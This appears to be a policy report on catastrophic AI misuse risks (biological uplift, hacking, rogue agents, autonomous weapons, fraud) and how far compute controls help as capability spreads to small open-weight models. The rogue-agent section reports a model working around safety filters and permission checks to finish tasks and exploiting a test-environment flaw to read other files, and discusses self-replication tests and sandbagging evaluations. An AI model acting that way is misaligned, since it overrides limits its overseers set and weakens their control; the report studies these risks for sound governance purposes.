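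Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the experts' average. It also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer planning tasks, above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80. Specialists' judgements were more mixed. Anthropic had them develop attack scenarios with a version of the model that had no safeguards, then rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The panel was too small, and disagreed too much, to support fine distinctions between one model and the next.

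In a separate exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence of crops against an engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and seven of the nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model. This suggests that AI can greatly help a trained biologist work in a neighbouring field, at least at the planning stage.

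Successive models have improved, though not steadily. *Section 2*, a digest of the system card for April's Claude Mythos Preview, gives the average number of critical failures in plans that people wrote with the help of three models: 5.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 6.6 for the newer Opus 4.6 and 4.3 for Mythos Preview. The higher figure for Opus 4.6 shows how noisy the measure is. The newest results, for Mythos 5.2 in November, come from another 16-hour exercise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the graders' estimate that participants would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, and asks what score would have put it above.

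Anthropic's testers noticed that the model guesses at figures and makes errors of scale, which knowledgeable users catch and others carry forward. The model is therefore more useful to people who already have training. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which Anthropic found scientists using Claude for biological research that it considered risky. So even a well-designed trial of novices may be testing the wrong people. A disaffected biologist with a model that saves two weeks at a time is probably the more immediate danger, and needs no more compute than a novice.

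### Models built for biology

Specialised biology models predict the shape of a protein, the effect of a mutation or a plausible genetic sequence, and they take far less computing to create than conversational models. AlphaFold 2, for example, took less than 10^23 FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, 29 H100s, which would fit in four ordinary servers, could do 10^23 FLOP in 100 days for about $390,000 at the 2024 price.

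Running such tools also takes little compute. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a Japanese article whose title means "the day AI creates biological weapons", reports that a drug-discovery model run in reverse generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. Compute plainly did not limit the list, but making a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules, and the article adds that quite a few scientists consider present precautions sufficient.

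How far these models can create new organisms is disputed. In 2026 *Science* published a study in which researchers used a genetic language model to design working bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. The blogger eukaryote, who has an academic background in bacteriophages, thinks the claim of novelty is overstated (*Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, 2026). eukaryote compares the model to a language model that has studied many copies of a famous poem and, given the first line, produces something very like the poem. On this reading, the genetic model mostly varied what it had seen. eukaryote still wants researchers to stop this line of work, because a later model might do more.

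Specialised tools are also hard to use without training. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a journalist with a doctorate in neuroscience describes looking up a protein in AlphaFold's database and understanding little of the results. Chatbots may remove this obstacle by running the tools and explaining the results. Most of the tools are open-source, so nobody can withdraw them.

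### An estimate of deaths, and doubts about it

If a general-purpose model can help amateurs make biological weapons, publishing its parameters gives that help to everyone. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that open-weight models at this level would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. The comparison is with a world in which only closed models with good safeguards have the ability. Most of the deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt took Covid-19 as the model, with about 30 million deaths, and guessed that open release would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%":

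30 million × 0.1% = 30,000 expected deaths a year

100,000 / 30 million ≈ 0.33% a year

Reaching the headline figure therefore requires either a probability about three times the one Greenblatt states or some weight on pandemics much worse than Covid-19. Greenblatt notes that rare, extreme pandemics dominate the average death toll, and calls the estimate very uncertain. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the expected damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

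Greenblatt still thought that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm. Open models let outside researchers study AI safety, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at about 30% and believed that even a modest reduction in that risk would outweigh the harm. He would not campaign for release, because the benefit is so uncertain, and he would change his mind about models that can greatly speed up AI research, copy themselves or help to invent new weapons. One objection is that outside safety researchers have mostly used small open models, so developers could keep most of the benefit by publishing only those and leaving virology out of their training data.

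The estimate depends on how many people would attempt an attack, and the sceptics have a good case on this point. As Transformer points out, the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year, yet its deadliest modern biological attack, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Few people want to commit mass murder, and those who do rarely have the skills, equipment and materials. There have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to show which of these shortages has kept the number low.

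The rarity of attacks is less reassuring if AI spreads the skill to carry them out. About 250,000 people earned such PhDs in the 25 years after 2001. Suppose one of them would have carried out an attack. If AI gave ten million more people similar ability, and they were no more malicious, the same rate would produce 40 attackers. This estimate is crude, and most of the 40 might do no more damage than the anthrax letters. But it means that the argument from intent depends on the argument from skill. AI adds few capable attackers if the novices of 2025 are representative, but it may add many if the errors that held them back have mostly gone.

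Success in the laboratory might not be enough, either. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and killed 14 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It might have killed far more if it had not handled the release badly. Sceptics can fairly cite delivery as a further, non-biological obstacle. This obstacle may be shrinking, since Anthropic's testers rated planning and logistics among the model's strengths.

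Events since 2025 do not test Greenblatt's figure. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so they have probably reached the level he had in mind, but with a yearly risk of 0.33%, even ten years without a catastrophe would be likely.

### Cyberattack

A few copies of a model may be enough to find a serious flaw in software that millions of machines run. Additional computing helps more here than in biology, because an AI agent can try again at once and test its own results, without waiting for cells to grow. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is:

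1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose an attempt takes 10 million tokens and succeeds 1% of the time. If attempts are independent, ten give about a 10% chance of at least one success and cost about $240 on the example model. A hundred attempts give 63% for about $2,400, and 460 give 99% for about $11,000. A large budget can therefore make an unreliable model fairly reliable without new training. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that makes an error in analyzing a program will tend to repeat it, so the gains should level off sooner than in this calculation.

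The same formula shows when a small model can match a large one. A model with 30 billion active parameters costs a tenth as much per token as the example model, so it can make ten times as many attempts for the same money. It matches the large model if at least 0.1% of its attempts succeed, a tenth of the large model's rate. This seems quite plausible for flaws that are easy to recognise once a model looks in the right place. But if an attack requires a long chain of correct steps, a small model's success rate may be practically zero, and a larger budget would not help. A fair comparison would run both models on the same software at the same total cost, and count the cost of checking false alarms.

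Anthropic's results show that better models still matter. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in its system card. On many general coding tests, it matched or exceeded its predecessor at about half the cost per task, so an attacker could run about twice as many tasks on the same budget. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and better training.

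In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos* that the model would have let any customer find previously unknown flaws in nearly all important software. By September, Anthropic was letting all users of Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, search source code for flaws, while filters still blocked more dangerous requests. The change makes sense if finding flaws helps defenders at least as much as attackers. Software companies have the source code and usually far more money for computing, and they can repair a flaw permanently. But an attacker needs only one flaw that those companies missed, or one that a hospital or power company has not yet repaired.

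Most cyberattacks are not catastrophic, because they cause losses that money can repair. A prolonged attack on a whole country's electricity, water and hospitals could kill many people, but these systems differ from one another, and breaking into thousands of them at once would take many agents working in parallel. Compute controls might make such an attack harder, but they are very unlikely to prevent a single serious intrusion.

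### AI agents outside their developer's control

A rogue agent is an AI system that runs on machines its developer doesn't control and acts without anyone's permission. It needs the same hardware as any other copy of the model, which for a small model is a single graphics card. The 16 chips that serve 53 copies of the example model would draw about 20 kilowatts and cost around $2,150 a day at the 2024 price.

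Fifty-three agents could do damage, perhaps as much as a gang of skilled criminals, but they would not overpower a government. That would presumably take many more agents, and hardware would again become a limit. A hundred times as many agents would need 1,600 chips and about 2 megawatts, and somebody is likely to notice the bill for a workforce of 97,000. Compute controls therefore do little about the first copies but might slow their growth. Slower growth makes little difference if a few copies can already do great harm, for instance by assisting with a biological weapon.

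Evidence on whether models could survive on their own is limited. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* split this ability into component skills and tested seven frontier models on 20 groups of tasks. No model could do everything. The best did well on 15 groups, and on 9 when the testers used the hardest versions. These models are now old, and the institute saw clear improvement across models even then. It also cautioned that a model that passed every task might still fail to combine the skills.

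These scenarios also require an agent to act on its abilities, either by its own choice or because someone tells it to. In Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1, the model worked around safety filters or permission checks to finish the user's task in fewer than 0.01% of the cases reviewed. An outside tester also saw it exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files elsewhere, which Anthropic rated as low in severity. Both findings show that an agent can exceed its limits without seeking independence, though neither was an escape. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low, up from very low.

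### Weapons, fraud and propaganda

An autonomous weapon carries its own computer, because an enemy can jam its radio link to a data centre. The computer can be small. Suppose a model with one billion parameters examines ten images a second at 1,000 tokens an image. It performs 2 × 10^13 operations a second, about 2% of an H100's peak speed. Training it on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold. A hundred thousand such weapons might kill on a catastrophic scale, but each carries its own chip, so the supply of airframes and explosives limits their number. Governments can try to control that supply through arms treaties and limits on military exports, but monitoring data centres would give them almost no information about these weapons.

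Fraud and disinformation are cheap as well. The example model could write a personal 500-token message to each of 340 million Americans for about $400,000, and a model a tenth the size could do it for $40,000. The harm is still seldom catastrophic, because it consists of many small losses. Banks and courts can compensate victims for some of them, and people become more suspicious as a trick spreads. Propaganda also competes for scarce attention, so the number of people it persuades grows more slowly than the number of messages.

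Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign. The model scored high enough to raise concern, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test had become too easy. The worrying cases are exceptional, such as a forged order or a false report of an attack that reaches a government during a nuclear crisis. A limit on chips would not prevent these cases, since each requires only one message.

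### Where compute controls can act

For biological advice, serious hacking and rogue agents, only the creation of a capable general-purpose model needs a large facility. A regulator can use a compute threshold to require the developer to test the model at that point, and could then demand safeguards or delay its release. That decision may still be hard, because test results can conflict. In 2025, the benchmarks alone would have alarmed a regulator, but the laboratory trial alone would have been reassuring.

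A developer can withdraw a model while it stays on the developer's servers. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how the US Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable. Anthropic switched the model off worldwide and restored it after the department lifted its restrictions. SecureBio considers the episode dangerously improvised. But even a well-prepared government could not withdraw a model once its parameters had been published or stolen. Protection would then have to come mostly from safeguards that do not rely on compute, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and repairing software.

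The table gives the computing that each scenario needs.

| Scenario | Creating the model | Running one copy | Running it at the scale of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological advice from a general-purpose model | About 10^26 FLOP for the example model; nothing if someone has published or stolen the parameters | A few dozen chips at most | The same copy: about four H100-hours for eight weeks of advice |
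| Design with a specialised biology model | Under 10^23 FLOP for AlphaFold 2, or at most 29 chips for 100 days; nothing for the many open-source tools | Little; six hours for 40,000 toxic molecules | The same copy; laboratory work and materials set the limit |
| Cyberattack | As for biological advice; possibly much less if small models find enough flaws | One chip to a few dozen | About $2,400 for 100 attempts at one target; many copies for a simultaneous attack on a country |
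| Rogue agents | As for biological advice | One graphics card to a few dozen chips | 16 chips for 53 copies; 29,000 for 97,000 |
| Autonomous weapons | About 6 × 10^21 FLOP for a small recognition model | One small on-board chip | One such chip per weapon |
| Fraud and disinformation | Nothing, if an open-weight model is good enough | One chip or graphics card | $40,000 to $400,000 for a message to every American |

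## Whether capability is moving to small models: theory and benchmark records

The cost of reaching a given level of AI ability falls every year, so AI that only the richest companies can build today should eventually run on cheap hardware. How much this weakens compute controls depends on how long it takes, and on whether the danger comes from a fixed level of ability or from having more capable AI than everyone else.

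### Two effects of greater efficiency

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) relates the money a developer spends on training to the capability of the resulting model. Hardware prices determine how many operations the money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how capable a model those operations produce. Both have improved quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

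This improvement makes a given capability cheaper, so more developers can afford to create it (the access effect). It also gives a developer who spends as much as before a better model (the performance effect). The largest spenders therefore reach each new capability first, and they have usually moved further ahead by the time others reach it.

Pilz and colleagues draw their curves without numbers, but the rates they cite allow a rough calculation. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and the computing needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together:

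yearly gain = 2^(12/24) × 2^(12/9) ≈ 1.4 × 2.5 ≈ 3.6

Suppose, as their model does, that budgets stay constant and that every developer has the same algorithms. Then the time by which a small spender trails a large one depends only on the ratio of their budgets:

lag in years = ln(ratio of budgets) / ln(3.6)

In the model, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget is 1.8 years behind, and one with a hundredth is 3.6 years behind. This lag never shrinks as training gets cheaper. In reality, the leaders keep raising their budgets, which lengthens the lag. The model also assumes that people use only models they trained themselves, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model that someone else paid to train.

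The leaders lose their advantage where a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra computing barely improved them after that. Some harmful tasks probably have a ceiling too. A fraudulent email only has to convince its reader, so once a small model can write a convincing one, the fraudster gains little from a larger model. Hacking is more like a contest, since defenders with better models can find and repair flaws first. Pilz and colleagues hope large developers will use their lead for defense, but they admit this won't always work. Even a very capable model of proteins might not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one.

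### Paying for ability at the time of use

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord considers what happens if training runs stop growing and models improve mainly by doing more computing on each task. Earlier experiments suggested that ten times as much inference often helps as much as 3 to 10 times as much training. Ord picks a value inside that range and proposes a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

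effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Take a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and let it use 10,000 times its normal inference, which is four orders of magnitude:

24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

The model should perform like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP (about 6 × 10^26), which Ord rounds to 10^27. The result is sensitive to the 0.7, and using the two ends of the experimental range instead gives 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP.

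If this is right, a threshold based on training compute will miss models that users can make dangerous later. The model in the example used a tenth of the compute that triggers duties under the EU's AI Act, yet it could match models well above that threshold. A regulator could try to count inference too, but Ord points out that the rule would then depend on what each user does with a model, which is much harder to police than the model itself.

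Ord also concludes that open-weight models would become less dangerous to release. When a developer improves a model through training, it pays once and everyone who downloads the model benefits, but if the improvement comes from inference, each user has to pay for it on every task, and so does anyone who steals the parameters.

How much protection this gives depends on how many tasks the user has. Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on 5.6 trillion tokens takes 10^24 FLOP. If the model normally uses 10,000 tokens on a task, the task costs about a quarter of a cent at the prices and chip speeds assumed earlier. With 10,000 times as much inference it costs $24, or perhaps $100 if the chips spend most of their time waiting for memory. Somebody who wants to monitor a whole population or run a large AI workforce could not afford this on every task, but somebody who needs one good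 answer about a pathogen, or one flaw in a hospital's software, could easily afford it. Training a model with 10^26.8 FLOP would cost about $2.5 billion, enough to pay for about 100 million of these $24 tasks. Ord's argument is therefore much stronger for harms that need many copies than for harms that need only a few.

The main objection, which Ord raises, is that many techniques for using more inference reach a plateau, beyond which more computing doesn't improve the model's performance. If GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, were given 100,000 times its usual computing, most of it might be wasted. Researchers have been raising these plateaus, however. OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much computing as the company's smallest reasoning model on a set of visual puzzles, and its scores were still rising. Extra inference helps most with long problems whose answers a program can check, such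 as mathematics and coding, and presumably helps little with recalling a fact that the model never learned.

Ord describes a second possibility that would remove much of the protection. Developers can use the extra inference during training and then build the result into the model's parameters. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, its Go program. The program's neural network could suggest moves without looking ahead, but it played much better when combined with a search procedure that looked many moves ahead and consulted the network thousands of times. DeepMind had this combined system play 25,000 games against itself, then trained the network to predict the moves the system chose. The new network played better without search than the old one had, and DeepMind repeated the process. If language models improve in the same way, the developer does the extra computation during training, and anyone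 who downloads the model gets the benefit with little computation of their own.

### What has happened since Ord wrote

Ord's premise has held only in part. Training compute grew more slowly at OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about three times as much as GPT-4 two years earlier, whereas training compute across the industry had been growing fivefold a year. But Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are both speculative. Inference did become a major source of progress. According to Epoch AI, the best scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length.

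The prediction about thresholds looks right. In Epoch AI's data, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the index after 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training, and Grok 4 scores 147 after an estimated 86 times as much. The difference in scores is well within the margin of error, but Kimi K2.5 is below the EU's threshold and Grok 4 is far above it. Longer reasoning is only part of the explanation, because Kimi's developer, Moonshot, could also draw on better algorithms and data than xAI could six months earlier.

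The prediction about open weights has done worse. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares the cost of running models on hacking tests. On tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the similarly capable open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another comparison, the slightly older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These are list prices, which include any profit the companies make, so they don't measure computing directly. Still, users clearly don't find open models too expensive to run. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a single company that hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice the volume that OpenAI was selling to software developers at the end of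 March.

Ord also expected inference to reduce the need for enormous data centres, because companies can spread it over many sites. But companies have kept building larger ones, possibly because customers want more inference than anyone can supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. This shortage supports Ord's broader point that computing limits how widely people can use a new model, though it limits a company serving millions of customers far more than one person asking a question.

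### How far behind open models and small models are

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models of any kind on each day from January to late May 2026. For each day, it counted the time since the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was three months, but it covered almost three years and the newer one covers only five months, so the difference is weak evidence that the gap is widening.

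"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, which suggests a lag of about seven months, since the leading models gain 14 points a year. Six or seven months is probably a fairer summary of the lag than four.

Even this lag is much shorter than the simple theory predicts. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers of open models, combined. For a tenfold difference in budgets, the formula above gives a lag of 1.8 years. Either efficiency improves faster in language models than it did in image recognition, or the smaller developers benefit from the larger ones' work, or the benchmarks overstate what the smaller developers' models can do. There is some evidence for all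 three.

Open models can be very large. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), it was by far the largest open-weight model and the first to exceed the original GPT-4 in size. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need the memory of 18 H100s. People can download such a model, but most of them would have to rent the hardware to run it.

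The best systematic record for small models is Epoch AI's from August 2025. It compared frontier models with the best open models that could run on a single gaming card, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. The small models trailed the frontier by six to seven and a half months on three of the four measures. They trailed by just over 12 months on the fourth, an online contest in which people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. On that measure small models were catching up, improving by 125 rating points a year while the frontier improved by 80.

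Epoch AI has not repeated the exercise, but newer scores suggest a similar lag. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same set of tests on every major model, published *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* in April 2026. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored the same as GPT-5 set to low reasoning effort, eight months after GPT-5 came out. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 set to medium effort. The lag behind GPT-5 at full effort would be somewhat longer.

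In August, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the same index, one point below open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from February, had scored 57, so Qwen was at least six months behind the frontier. The near-tie with much larger models may reflect the index as much as the model. Artificial Analysis' current page, *Qwen3.8 27B*, gives the model a score of 20, probably because the company has since moved to harder tests.

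People with better machines can run more capable models. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open model that fits on an Apple laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. Its score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, which the article describes as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months. Twice the score on a benchmark index does not mean twice the intelligence, so it is more useful to compare the score with those of other models. The leading closed model scored 60 at the end of April 2026 and the best open models scored 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

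Costs have fallen even faster than the lag suggests. Epoch AI found that the price per token for the same performance dropped more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though unevenly across tasks. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some scores get cheaper much faster. In January 2025, reaching 75% on a test of doctoral-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a drop of at least 80-fold a year.

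If prices fall 13-fold a year, a task that costs $24 today will cost under $2 next year and about 14 cents the year after. This undermines the remaining protection in Ord's argument, because the user's bill falls almost as fast as anyone can find uses for more inference. But better chips, fuller use of each chip and competition between sellers all lower prices without making the model any smaller, so falling prices don't prove that capability has moved to small models. If training costs fell at the same rate, which Epoch AI's figure doesn't show, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would be 11 months behind, which is closer to the observed lag than the 1.8 years above.

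### What small models could do in the wrong hands

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) directly measured how much smaller models have become at a given level of performance, then estimated how much computing various kinds of misuse would take. Puri, who works at RAND, collected scores for over 5,000 open-weight models from a public leaderboard and averaged each model's results on six benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, science and instruction following. For each date, Puri took all the models that had passed a certain average score and found the size below which a quarter of them fell. For a score of 35%, that size dropped about tenfold in a year.

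The tenfold figure covers roughly 2024, because the leaderboard closed in February 2025. It applies to a score of 35%, when the best model on the leaderboard scored 52%. The method might also exaggerate the trend, because people publish many slightly altered versions of popular small models. Each version that reaches 35% lowers the measured size, even if nobody has built a smaller capable model.

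Newer rankings support the general direction. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* listed K2 Horizon, a 7-billion-parameter model, with a score of 263. Gemma 4 31B, which was among the best small models in April, scored 254. In under eight months, model size fell more than fourfold with no loss on this index.

To estimate what misuse would require, Puri modelled four campaigns on real cases:

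- **Fraudulent emails.** In 2015, criminals impersonated employees of the network company Ubiquiti and stole over $46 million. The simulated version sends about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees over two weeks.
- **Political posts.** About 13,000 automated accounts posted some 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum. A language model writes them all in the simulation.
- **Fake nude images.** The app DeepNude, released in 2019, made such images from ordinary photographs. The simulation produces about 100,000 images, which criminals could use for blackmail.
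- **Cloned voices.** A model listens to a victim on the telephone, writes a reply and speaks it in a relative's voice, all within a second or two.

Puri broke each campaign into steps, such as writing a post or generating an image, and measured the computing each step needed on an NVIDIA V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. Puri then ran a simulation that varied the uncertain quantities, such as post length and model size, and widened the resulting range tenfold in both directions to allow for omitted work and better software. One V100 or one Apple desktop computer could handle most of the range for every campaign. Ten V100s, which anyone could buy second-hand for a few thousand dollars, were more than enough for even the upper limits.

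These campaigns need little computing. The largest simulated version of the political campaign has 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, written by a model with 30 billion parameters. By the inference formula, that takes 6 × 10^17 FLOP, which one H100 could do in about 25 minutes. Any limit on computing strict enough to stop it would also restrict ordinary companies.

Puri makes this last point by comparing the campaigns with five legitimate uses of AI, and reports that all five need more computing than any of the campaigns. The study's own inputs don't support this. The table compares Puri's figures for the legitimate uses with totals for the two text campaigns, calculated using the rule of two operations per parameter per token.

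| Activity | Computing (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training a system that recommends products or adverts | 10^18 to 10^19 |
| Predicting the shapes of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Recognising objects for a self-driving car, 4 hours | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| **Political campaign, 50,000 to 100,000 posts** | 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 |
| **Fraud campaign, 2,500 to 25,000 emails** | 10^15 to 7.5 × 10^17 |
| Screening a company's email for fraud, 8 hours | 10^14 to 10^15 |
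| Transcribing calls for a 20-person call centre, 8 hours | 10^13 to 10^14 |

Only the recommendation system clearly needs more than both campaigns. Email screening and call transcription need less. The study also undercounts the email tokens. It counts 800,000, but a thousand employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each make 10 million, which would raise the total to about 10^16.

Puri's conclusion survives these errors because it requires only that harmful and legitimate uses overlap in the compute they need. A rule strict enough to stop the fraudster would also stop the researcher who studies proteins, and would probably affect the researcher first. The alternatives Puri considers also have weaknesses. Regulators could test what models can do instead of counting operations, but a dishonest developer can make a model do badly on the tests. Watermarks and content filters are no better, since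 users can often use prompts to get around a model's safeguards, and the script of a telephone fraud may look just like that of an honest sales call.

All four campaigns cause real harm, but fraud and propaganda of this kind rarely become catastrophic, so they may not count as catastrophic risks. Puri says that the Brexit posts are thought to have influenced the vote, but the number of posts doesn't show how many people they persuaded. Puri also accepts that scale matters for mass surveillance and drone swarms, and that limits on computing would help there. The simulation measures how much computing the models use but doesn't test whether they would succeed. For that, Puri relies on other experiments, including one in which models with 7 billion parameters were as politically persuasive as many larger ones. Because persuasiveness seems to level off as models grow, the study is more convincing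 about persuasion than about tasks such as hacking, where larger models still do better.

### Harder tests and unreleased models

Developers of open models may tune them to well-known benchmarks. A public benchmark shows them what kind of question to practise on, and sometimes the questions and answers end up in the training data. A comparison of 17 benchmarks in 2026 suggests that this matters a lot. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on benchmarks with public questions, and 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks. The gap on both kinds was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has grown since. The way private tests are run may also contribute to the longer lag, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work slightly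 worse than the original.

Stanford HAI (2026) also found that the gap reopened in 2025 after briefly closing the year before, while Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. In the era of reasoning models, an open model took 8.5 months to match the first closed one. In the current era of AI agents, it took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. Both findings can be true, because Cloutier and colleagues measure the time taken to match the first closed model of an era, and the leading closed models have improved by then. Their trend also rests on only three eras, which they defined themselves. Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

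A more specific weakness of small models is that they know less. On Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, which also penalises invented answers, GPT-5 scored −10 at both the low and medium settings, while Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and Gemma 4 31B scored −45. More reasoning cannot close this gap, because a model with fewer parameters stores fewer facts. On agentic tasks, however, Qwen3.5 27B scored 55, compared with 46 for GPT-5 at the medium setting.

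This pattern matters for the scenarios in which a few copies of a model are enough. A personal computer can now run a model with overall scores close to those of the models that novices used in the 2025 laboratory trial. But advice on viruses draws heavily on specialised knowledge, so the small model is probably a worse adviser than its overall score implies, at least until someone connects it to a good library. Hacking and survival outside a developer's control depend more on agentic skills, where small models are catching up faster.

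AISI has tested the larger open models directly on hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and found GLM-5.2 comparable to the best closed models released four months earlier. It also tested them on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. In 2025 the institute measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

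The newest closed models may have widened the gap again. AISI warns that open models might not repeat the large jumps it saw in April 2026 from Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. By October, a newer version, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind on a combined score for hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Despite this lag, GLM-5.3 could still harm people with unrepaired browsers. It could take a repair that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users and turn it into a working attack for roughly $1,000.

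All of these lags start when a closed model goes on sale, but companies often have the model well before then. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training. They estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable, its public version. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in that period can warn governments and software makers before release. A delay of nearly four months before release plus a lag of six or seven months after it would give defenders 10 or 11 months before an equivalent open model appeared, and longer before a small one did, but only if the company looks for the ability and tells them about it.

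### Where small models get their ability

A small model can take a lot of compute to train, because developers now train small models on far more text than earlier theory recommended. The extra training is done once, and the resulting model takes little compute to run. Epoch AI found that the amount of training text per active parameter in open-weight models has risen about threefold a year since 2022. Alibaba, for example, used about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train Qwen2.5-14B, twice what Meta used for Llama 2 70B, a model five times the size. At the rates assumed earlier, training Qwen2.5-14B would take about 460 H100s running for 100 days. A cluster that size is beyond a hobbyist's reach but far too small to detect by satellite.

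Developers can also improve small models through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a strong model's answers to many questions. Epoch AI gives results for versions of Alibaba's Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1. R1 solved 79.8% of problems from a mathematics competition, while the distilled models with 32 billion, 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters solved 72.6%, 55.5% and 28.9%, respectively. On a broader test of science, R1 scored 71.5% and the same three models scored 62.1%, 49.1% and 33.8%. Epoch AI's analyst would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than the original could keep the same range of abilities.

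Distillation also takes little computing. About 4 billion tokens of R1's answers are enough, and training a 32-billion-parameter model on them takes around 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or $3,000 of rented H100 time at the 2024 price. A regulator who looked only at this final step would miss nearly all of the computing, which went into the teacher and the student's original training. Without the teacher, the student would be much weaker, so limits on the largest training runs could also slow the progress of small models, after some delay.

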